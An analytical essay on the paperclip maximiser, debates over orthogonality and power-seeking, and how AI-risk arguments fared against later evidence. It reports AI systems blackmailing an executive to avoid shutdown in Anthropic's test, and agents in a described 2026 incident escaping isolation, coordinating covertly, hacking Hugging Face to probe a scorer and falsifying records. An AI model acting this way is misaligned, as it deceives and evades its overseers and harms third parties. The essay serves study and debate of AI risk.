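Eliezer Yudkowsky says he always meant the story in this second way. In October 2022 he complained on Twitter that people misunderstood it. A puzzled reader asked about this in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, since Bostrom's book and several popular explanations used the example in the way Yudkowsky rejected. One reply explained that in Yudkowsky's version the developers had wanted something more useful, but the machine ended up pursuing paperclips.

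LessWrong's main entry on the story was called "Paperclip Maximizer" in September 2020, but by April 2023 its editors had renamed it "Squiggle Maximizer". Squiggles are tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask a machine to make, so the new name makes it harder to imagine that the machine was given a bad instruction.

In revising LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry, the editors also changed their account of the story's history. They first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally a message from Yudkowsky to a mailing list. In one version they called inner alignment failure "the originally intended lesson", but in a later version they attributed this claim to Yudkowsky.

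The later wording is better because the early texts don't settle what Yudkowsky meant. A message he sent on 11 March 2003 may be the earliest version. The passage people usually quote from it describes hostile AIs that use pure computational intelligence to make endless paperclips, but doesn't explain how they got that goal. In another message, from February 2004, Yudkowsky says that a machine can learn everything it needs to turn the world into paperclips while its target stays constant, but this doesn't explain where the target came from.

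Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't fit either reading perfectly. The programmers in it make a mistake in designing the goal system, but Bostrom doesn't say they asked for paperclips, and he doesn't mention training. Only the factory in his 2014 book clearly involves a bad instruction. Yudkowsky may well have had something else in mind, but Bostrom's book gives good support to people who read the story as a warning about instructions.

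The difference matters mainly for the fourth premise. If the danger comes from a bad instruction, a critic can reply that no company would tell a superintelligence to make paperclips at any cost. One participant in the discussion worried that readers who rightly dismiss that possibility may then dismiss the risk from AI altogether. If the danger comes from training, a better instruction may not help, because the machine may never adopt it as its goal. A forecaster then has to use evidence from actual systems to estimate how reliably training produces the goal developers want.

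### Too clever to misunderstand

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the story makes the machine both brilliant and stupid. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he mocked the idea of an AI that can transmute elements and rewire brains but causes havoc because it misunderstands a simple request. He argues that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so a machine that can outwit humanity should know that the factory's owner doesn't want to be turned into paperclips.

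This would be a contradiction if the machine had to misunderstand the request, but it doesn't have to. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, had already explained in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfil it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole often knows exactly what parliament meant to tax, and this knowledge helps him avoid the tax. Similarly, the machine can understand what its owner wants and use this knowledge to hide its plans from him. Bostrom's 2014 book makes a similar point with a machine that acts on the goal its programmers gave it even if it knows they meant something else.

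Pinker accepts the distinction this reply needs, since he says in the same book that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a machine can be smart without wanting to do what people mean. His objection is even weaker on the training reading, because the machine never received an instruction it could misread.

We might try to make the machine want to do what we mean. In 2003 Bostrom himself suggested asking a superintelligence to help work out what we really intend by our request. Bensinger answers that developers have to give the machine this goal before it is intelligent enough to help them. If they fail, a later, cleverer version will understand their mistake but have no reason to correct it. This makes the task harder but not impossible, so we can't use the story to estimate how often developers would succeed.

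Pinker also doubts that people clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. This is an objection to the forecast, since clever people can make a terrible mistake without any contradiction. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear physics very well and still badly underestimated its power. But engineers also catch many errors in tests, and a forecaster has to allow for that.

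### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for the fault in the word "intelligence". They reduce the argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They conclude that people who accept both premises are using "intelligence" in two senses. The premise about control requires *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise about goals requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid, even if both premises are true.

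To repair the argument, we would have to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. A machine with general intelligence should be able to reflect on whether its goal is a good one. People do this and sometimes change their goals. That makes the second premise doubtful.

Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they don't threaten humanity, because they represent nothing outside the game. A dangerous program would have to go beyond this frame and take into account, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

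But a machine that can think beyond the game should also be able to question its goal, so the second premise is in doubt again. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program that could think of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. They find it arbitrary to assume that the program could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine can consider both thoughts but won't necessarily accept both. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For a machine that cares only about Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, means that the killing would lead to fewer wins. If the killing doesn't change the number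 of wins, the killing has zero utility, so the machine correctly rejects the claim.

We could define the claim without referring to the machine's goal, for example as the claim that killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments. The machine can agree, but Häggström expects it to respond, "Yes, but so what". He concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, provided it is broad enough.

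In Müller and Cannon's own example, a general reconsiders every battle because she wants to win the war. This shows that an agent can move between frames without giving up its final goal. A contradiction arises only if we add the premise that any agent able to reflect on a bad goal will abandon it. The contradiction in the puzzle of the rod and the slot also depends on an added premise.

Müller and Cannon point out that humans revise their goals, but this doesn't show that every intelligent agent must. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility, so it requires only one possible agent that doesn't. Human behaviour is better evidence against the forecast that advanced systems will keep whatever goals they start with. Häggström replies that people change their goals partly because they don't know what they want, and that a machine might know clearly what it wants. That could be true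 of some machines, but he gives no evidence about how common such machines would be.

### Would reason change the goal?

Someone may still think a truly rational agent could not go on wanting paperclips. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings have better moral insight and are more motivated to act on it, while Hume denied this. Yudkowsky once held a view close to Kant's, writing in a mailing-list exchange (Yudkowsky, 1998) that if something really was the moral thing to do, people could rely on superintelligent beings to be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2004), Yudkowsky called his belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

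Häggström sets out what would have to be true for reason to correct the machine's goal:

- there are objective moral truths;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them;
- any such agent that knows them must act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three claims. If all three are true, and morality doesn't happen to favour paperclips, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible. So this objection threatens even the thought experiment, unlike the charges about misunderstanding and the two meanings of "intelligence".

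Häggström admits that he can't dismiss this objection by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. He concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal is possible, which the objection denies.

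Even if reason did correct the machine's goal, people might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that followed that morality might replace human brains with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a more recent objection that doesn't depend on moral truth. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once the machine has stopped wanting paperclips, failing to pursue that goal doesn't violate this requirement. To criticise it for giving up the goal, we would need a standard for judging which goals are worth having, and people who defend instrumental convergence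 usually avoid such standards.

Bostrom would reply that the machine has to decide before its goal changes. Suppose that at noon it can press a button that will change its goal a minute later. At noon it still wants paperclips, and it expects to lose 999 million of them by pressing the button. It therefore has a reason not to press it, whatever it would think afterwards. This reply works for a change that the machine chooses by comparing consequences. It doesn't rule out a rational agent losing interest in a goal, or its goals drifting as it learns.

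The paperclip maximiser can't lose interest in paperclips, because Yudkowsky defines it as always choosing the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Within the thought experiment, it follows that the maximiser will protect its goal. But the definition is an idealisation. Bostrom said in 2003 that his reasoning applied to a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal, and that humans might not have one. The timing problem is therefore mainly a reason to be cautious about real systems, which may not have a single goal or plan every change to it.

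Even an ideal maximiser will sometimes give up its goal. Häggström imagines it captured by a more powerful AI that can read its code and whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses to adopt this goal, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Its original goal therefore leads it to resist most changes to that goal, but not all.

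### Do most goals lead to power?

The second premise is that *most* goals give reason to gain resources, so a single story about paperclips can't establish it. In 2021 Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to prove a version of it mathematically. They defined the power of a situation as its average value over a wide range of goals, and proved that in many environments the best strategy for a random goal tends to lead to situations with more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the conditions for such results as reasonably broad.

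For example, suppose a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. We give each of the four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1 to represent a random goal. The switched-off outcome scores 0.5 on average, while the best of the other three scores 0.75 on average. The best of all four outcomes is among those three in 75% of cases, so a machine with a random goal will usually keep running.

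But developers don't choose goals at random. If they train their machines to accept being switched off, and the training works nine times out of ten, only 10% of the machines will prefer to keep running, even though the four outcomes are the same as before. The calculation still shows that having more options is useful for many goals, but we can't use it to predict which goals real machines will have.

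Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the claim that agents will seek power but thinks it may have limited use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's goal, we can't always say which option gives it more power. A machine choosing between a factory and a fleet of ships may gain more power from either, depending on its goal. The problem is smaller if one option would give the machine control of nearly everything, including the factory and the ships. Tarsney therefore thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. That description fits the paperclip maximiser better than a system that people can easily control.

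In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Most people would find more money useful, but few of them rob banks. Similarly, a machine might have some reason to want more resources without having enough reason to take them from all of humanity. Thorstad's criticism doesn't make the paperclip story inconsistent, because the machine in the story wants only paperclips and has no reason ever to stop. But it does mean that anyone who uses the story as a forecast needs evidence about how strong the reasons to take resources will be in real systems, and what will count against them.

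### Three claims about intelligence and goals

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) complains that people who worry about AI switch between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an intelligent AI won't necessarily be friendly. A stronger one is that it has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so attempts to make a friendly AI are extremely unlikely to succeed.

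The paperclip maximiser supports the weakest claim, which even some sceptics accept. In a debate published by Econlib (2016), for instance, a sceptic who doubts other arguments about AI risk agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". The story gives no reason to accept the strongest claim, since two things can vary independently in principle and still usually go together in practice. Tall people are usually heavier, for example, even though a tall person can be light.

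The claim that the risk is substantial matters most for policy, and it requires a judgement about how people will build and train AI systems. Häggström thinks his defence of the argument establishes only that the risk is greater than zero. He bases his own estimate, around 10% over the next hundred years, on the reasons in a whole book about AI rather than on the logic of the paperclip maximiser.

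## How arguments about AI catastrophe were reread as systems appeared

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, no AI system could hold a sensible conversation, let alone work on a problem by itself for days, so nobody could check his forecasts against a comparable system. By 2026 such systems existed, and both people worried about catastrophe and sceptics claimed the systems had proved them right.

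In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such claims. He observed that when a prediction fails, scientists seldom abandon the theory, but keep its core and change one of the assumptions around it. Such a change is progressive if the revised theory also makes a new prediction that succeeds. A theory is degenerating if its revisions only accommodate one failed prediction after another.

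When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found that planet, Neptune, within one degree of the place he had calculated. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but astronomers searched for decades without finding the planet he proposed, Vulcan.

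No published work seems to have applied this test in detail to the arguments about AI catastrophe. The arguments fit it imperfectly because they come from many authors who never agreed on one theory, but most share a core claim that people may build very capable systems with goals nobody wanted and then fail to stop them. The assumptions around this core, about how fast the systems improve, where their goals come from and how they gain power, have all changed since 2014.

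### From a sudden leap to a gradual loss of control

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identifies three features of the argument in Bostrom's book. On this reading, Bostrom attributes the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He expects capabilities to rise in a sudden jump, and he therefore considers an existential catastrophe likely.

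Adamczewski calls the jump crucial to the argument. If a system makes it within days, its makers can't learn from the mistakes of slightly weaker systems, whereas they can correct many failures along the way if the same progress takes twenty years.

Later authors described catastrophes that didn't require a sudden jump in AI capability. Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, described a slower one in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In it, people hand more and more decisions to trained systems, but training rewards only what people can measure. A system might therefore reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes. Each step looks like progress, and people gradually lose the ability to change course. In the second half of the story, some systems also learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. Other authors turned to dangers that don't depend on alignment, such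 as criminals or governments misusing AI.

In a 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the researcher Ben Garfinkel said the classic arguments relied too much on a single system becoming enormously capable before anyone had experience with similar ones. He also objected to treating a system's abilities and goals as parts that engineers add one after the other, when engineers usually train both together. If a cleaning robot smashes the plates, its makers conclude that it doesn't work yet and keep training it, rather than deciding they have built an excellent robot with a bad goal.

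People continued to discuss the older idea alongside the newer ones. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, one based on power-seeking and the other on the rapid progress that human-level AI might set off.

A critic may find it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. If a man says a restaurant is bad because of its food, learns that the food is good, and then blames the service, he may be right about the service. But we would want to know whether he had noticed it before his first argument failed.

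The gradual version of the argument makes predictions that the older one didn't. If systems improve step by step and training gives some of them goals that nobody intended, small failures of this kind should appear in ordinary systems years before any catastrophe and become more serious as the systems improve. A sudden leap would leave few such signs, so small failures support the gradual version much more than they support a leap.

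### What GPT-4 knew about human values

GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares more optimistic. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years that alignment would be very hard.

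Barnett did not accuse them of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He distinguished three things that a system might do:

- understand what people value, perhaps without ever telling anyone;
- tell people how good or bad an outcome is, in a form they can check and use;
- act on those values itself.

MIRI's writers called the second task the value identification problem and thought it was hard because human values are complex. Barnett thinks GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it at roughly the level of an average person. He agrees that this leaves the third task unsolved.

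Several of the older texts support him. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that injures or kills her. Yudkowsky comments, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." In 2016 Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." A year later he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI, and the first problem he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

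The three replied that their argument had always been about motivation. As Soares put it, "the hard bit is in making it care". Texts from before GPT-4 support this. In a technical agenda published in 2017, MIRI wrote that it isn't enough for a system to work out people's intentions, because "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them".

Both readings are therefore partly right. MIRI's writers did expect that a system might know what people want and not care. They also expected that getting a usable description of what people want would be a separate, serious problem, and GPT-4 is evidence against that. Yudkowsky praised a 2010 remark that controlling the earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, which suggests why they expected this second problem. If computers learn to understand language only just before they become dangerous,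 people have no time to use that ability to make them safe. Bensinger later admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early.

Bensinger's essay about the genie, which many people cite for the reply about motivation, fits Barnett's reading quite well. The machine in it cares very much about the goal its programmers wrote down and doesn't care that they meant to write something else. This is the bad-instruction reading of the paperclip story.

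A better defence of the older worry is that a description of human values may work for ordinary questions but fail when a powerful system searches for the outcome that scores highest. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 10,000. Someone who asks it about ten plans will probably see no mistakes, but a system that searches a million plans will find about 100 that the model misjudges. If some of these are terrible plans that the model rates too highly, one of them could easily get the highest score. GPT-4's good answers to users don't show how reliable its judgements would be in such a search.

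By Lakatos's test, if MIRI's writers dropped the claim about specification and said they had never made it, they would merely be explaining away a failed prediction. The claim about motivation can do better because it predicts that systems that describe human values well will sometimes act against them. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects the opposite. He finds it conceivable that GPT-4's good behaviour was fake but more plausible that alignment generalises well, though he says this doesn't guarantee that smarter systems will be easy to align. Researchers have to look at what systems do as well as what they say to find out who is right.

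### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published such a test in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model could use the affair to blackmail him.

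Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers varied the story, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, and some did so when nobody threatened them but the company's new plans conflicted with their assigned goal. With neither pressure, the models almost never did. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

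The result is internally valid if these models, in this story, behaved as reported. A claim about office assistants that read real email also needs external validity, so it has to specify what the blackmail corresponds to outside the story. A careful interpretation is that the models' safety training does not reliably prevent harmful acts when such acts are the obvious way to reach a goal. The result does not show that models will blackmail people in 96% of offices. The researchers built the story to leave the model few other options, and they put the shutdown and the affair close together in a small set of emails. Real inboxes contain thousands of dull messages, and evidence of an executive's affair would seldom appear near a plan to replace the software.

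*Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises research on AI "scheming" by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to sign. The ape researchers grew fond of their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into ambiguous behaviour. The psychologist Herbert Terrace thought his chimpanzee Nim was making sentences until he studied the films and saw that Nim was often responding to signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and his colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research, including missing control conditions, too little theory about what scheming is, and words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the research is meant to test.

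Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's study, which reported rates over many runs and compared versions with and without a threat. But the question about Nim's teachers still applies. A model that has learned from millions of stories may continue this one in the way that its details suggest. Blackmail would then show that the model recognises a familiar plot, whereas in the older arguments a system works out for itself that it can't reach its goal if someone shuts it down. We can't tell from the rates which explanation is right. The difference may not matter much to the executive, who receives the same email either way, but it matters a lot to a forecaster. Role-play depends on cues in the story, while a system that reasons about its goal should act similarly without them.

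Models may also notice that someone is testing them. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If suspecting a test caused this difference, staged tests could make models look safer than they are. But the researchers did not randomly assign what the model believed, so something else may explain part of the gap. For example, a model that had already chosen a harmless answer might be more likely to add that the case looked like a test.

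Many of the students in the mouse experiment also doubted that their situation was real. In both cases, the staging could bias the result in either direction. A contrived plot may draw out behaviour that would never occur in an office, but subjects who suspect a test may also hold back from things they would otherwise do. We can't learn which effect is larger by running the same scenario more times.

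### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. It ran many agents with reduced safeguards, each a copy of a model working through a task by itself. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around controls designed to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

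The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 later took part in the attack.

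Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the software they had to attack had no weakness they could exploit in the prescribed way. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI apparently never used the check, so the agents could have passed by just handing in the answers.

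Early reports, including Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, gave the simpler motive of stealing the answers. The investigator Ajeya Cotra had believed this too, as she explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had also expected a few separate escapes, or perhaps one agent with several helpers. She did not expect hundreds of agents to cooperate, or some of them to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something.

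The investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. On LessWrong, several readers objected that the investigators couldn't question the main model involved. They also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, because it had taken part in the activity. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. An unreleased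 model was responsible for most of the rest.

The findings support some of the older claims about advanced AI much better than others:

| Older claim | What happened in July 2026 | Support for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A system pursues a goal by means its makers would forbid | Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get a passing score | Strong |
| Whatever its goal, a system looks for information, access and help | The agents looked for all three | Some, but their task was hacking, so access was close to the goal itself |
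| A system resists being shut down | Some agents ended their own runs early to help others | None |
| A system deceives people until it is strong enough to win | Agents falsified some records of their actions, mostly to fool the scorer | Little |
| One system suddenly leaps ahead of all others | Many agents of two models worked together | None |
| People can't regain control | The attack wound down within days, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model | None |

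The agents that ended their runs early do not fit easily with the simple claim that every system will protect itself. Some had concluded that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to lose by stopping. Even so, they seem to have behaved more like members of a team than like the lone maximiser in the paperclip story.

The record on deception is mixed as well. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries that agents had produced on purpose. These entries were small trials and easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the investigators read the same transcripts the scorer would have read, so more convincing false entries aimed at the scorer could have misled them too.

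### Did the agents go rogue?

Much of the public argument was about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had cheated to do what people asked. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University told Live Science that the models had not developed an agenda of their own.

In *Going rogue*, Häggström thinks this description is accurate but gives false comfort. In the classical version of the story, the paperclip maximiser doesn't develop a new agenda either. If "not rogue" covers a machine that turns the earth into paperclips, then calling a system "not rogue" doesn't mean we have nothing to worry about.

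He is right about the phrase, but not quite right that the agents only did what people asked. OpenAI says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The company wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. Such a gap can come from how people wrote the task or from what training rewarded. These are also the two readings of the paperclip story. The investigators could not settle which it was, because the causes of the behaviour were outside their remit. METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how training produced the "motives" behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause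 investigations*.

Sceptics give more ordinary explanations. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, sees the incident as a sign of how unpredictable language models are, and notes that the test's creators had often seen agents ignore the suggested approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene. One reader in the LessWrong discussion blamed the test, arguing that agents given an impossible task can score only by cheating.

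The agents had hacking tasks, reduced safeguards and, in many cases, no honest way to succeed, so we can't infer how often agents will attack other companies while they book flights or write reports. But Hugging Face, unlike the executive in Anthropic's story, was real, and so was the harm to it. Anthropic admitted at the end of July that its own models had caused three similar incidents, which makes it less convincing to blame something peculiar to OpenAI's set-up.

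The philosopher Maarten Boudry denies that the agents had the kind of goals that evolved creatures have. In comments he wrote before METR's account appeared, he saw no evidence that they had resisted shutdown, and said that the matter ended when Hugging Face's security team stepped in. He compares them to a chess program that plays ruthlessly but doesn't mind if someone switches it off before its winning move. The later evidence supports him on shutdown, but not on when the matter ended. Greenblatt relays OpenAI's statement that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. Boudry also accepts that a model could imitate self-preservation from human writing, and that we might be unable to tell the imitation from real self-preservation. If so, the fact that models didn't evolve gives little assurance that they won't act to preserve themselves.

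Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents that secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit later models and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. Her percentage expresses a feeling, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover, and cheating on a test may be much easier than the remaining steps. She also made a checkable prediction at the end of August 2026, that leading agents would probably be *capable* of setting up such a hidden operation within six months.

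By Lakatos's test, the incident is a partial success for the people who were worried. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points to a prediction in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that he helped to write. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would train the next models to complete long tasks, and that this would give them goals based on succeeding at tasks. Many people thought at the time that language models merely imitate human text and so have no goals that could go wrong. The agents' pursuit of a passing score fits the prediction very well and fits the idea of harmless imitation badly.

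However, the prediction was less bold than it looks. Alexander himself says that AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years. Predicting the details that surprised Cotra, such as the scale of the cooperation and the sacrifices, would have been far more impressive, but nobody seems to have done so. A moderator on LessWrong wrote that people had foreseen the event only "in the macro". Readers can also more easily see a prediction as fulfilled in hindsight when an essay names no dates, so a scenario with dates is a fairer test.

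### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives its predictions month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he thought it was taking unacceptable risks, wrote it with Alexander and three others. In the scenario, AI takes over more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress until the systems far surpass humans. This is a slower version of Bostrom's leap, with months of automated research instead of days. Prospect describes the arms race between the United States and China that follows, and the two endings readers can choose from. In the worse one, the AI kills most people with a bioweapon and drones hunt down the survivors.

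"AI 2027" never claimed that its exact course of events was likely. Its writers treated 2027 as a plausible date for the key advances, and some expected a later one. The dates are still useful because readers can compare each one with what happened.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. In early 2026, the team behind it checked its predictions for 2025 and found that, on the measures they could count, progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, if a test score had been predicted to rise from 40 to 60 during the year, a rise to 53 would count as 65%. At that pace, those 23 months of progress would take about 35 months, until early 2028. This is only a rough estimate, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research, so an early delay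 could grow.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions since the scenario appeared. At the end of 2025, the group's new forecasting model put fully automated programming in the early 2030s. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, much faster than the earlier estimate of about seven months. Forecasters should revise their dates when new data arrive. But if the dates keep moving, a critic needs to know more than how the pace was graded, including what result would make the group give up the idea that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence.

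The grade is also limited because the forecasters chose the measures and did the grading themselves, although they published their reasoning. More importantly, they could grade only the first stages. When a model reaches a predicted test score on time, we learn little about whether later models will deceive their makers or whether governments will race each other. The same is true of Carlsmith's estimate, where confirming the early premises doesn't establish the later ones.

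The best-known alternative to the scenario is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), in which two Princeton computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They argue mainly that a new method affects society only after companies turn it into products and people change how they work, which usually takes decades. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and useful products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

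A score of 65% for the pace of progress therefore does little to settle Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027*. Even 100% would not refute them, because they expect impressive test results to turn into economic change slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say it is hard to find a middle ground because the two sides make such different assumptions about how technology affects society. In November 2025, however, the two sides published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing tests and that nobody had solved alignment.

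The Hugging Face incident bears more directly than the grading does on an argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. They doubted the paperclip story because a system that follows orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. In July 2026 a system did fail early, before OpenAI had released it, and the company withdrew it, which is roughly what they would expect. But the failure damaged another company even though it happened during a test, so slow adoption can't protect people from harm that a model causes before it becomes a product.

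The two views' predictions should differ more clearly over the next year or so. *AI 2027* implies that AI systems should soon do most AI research and make progress visibly faster, even if its timeline slips by a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to keep the effects gradual.
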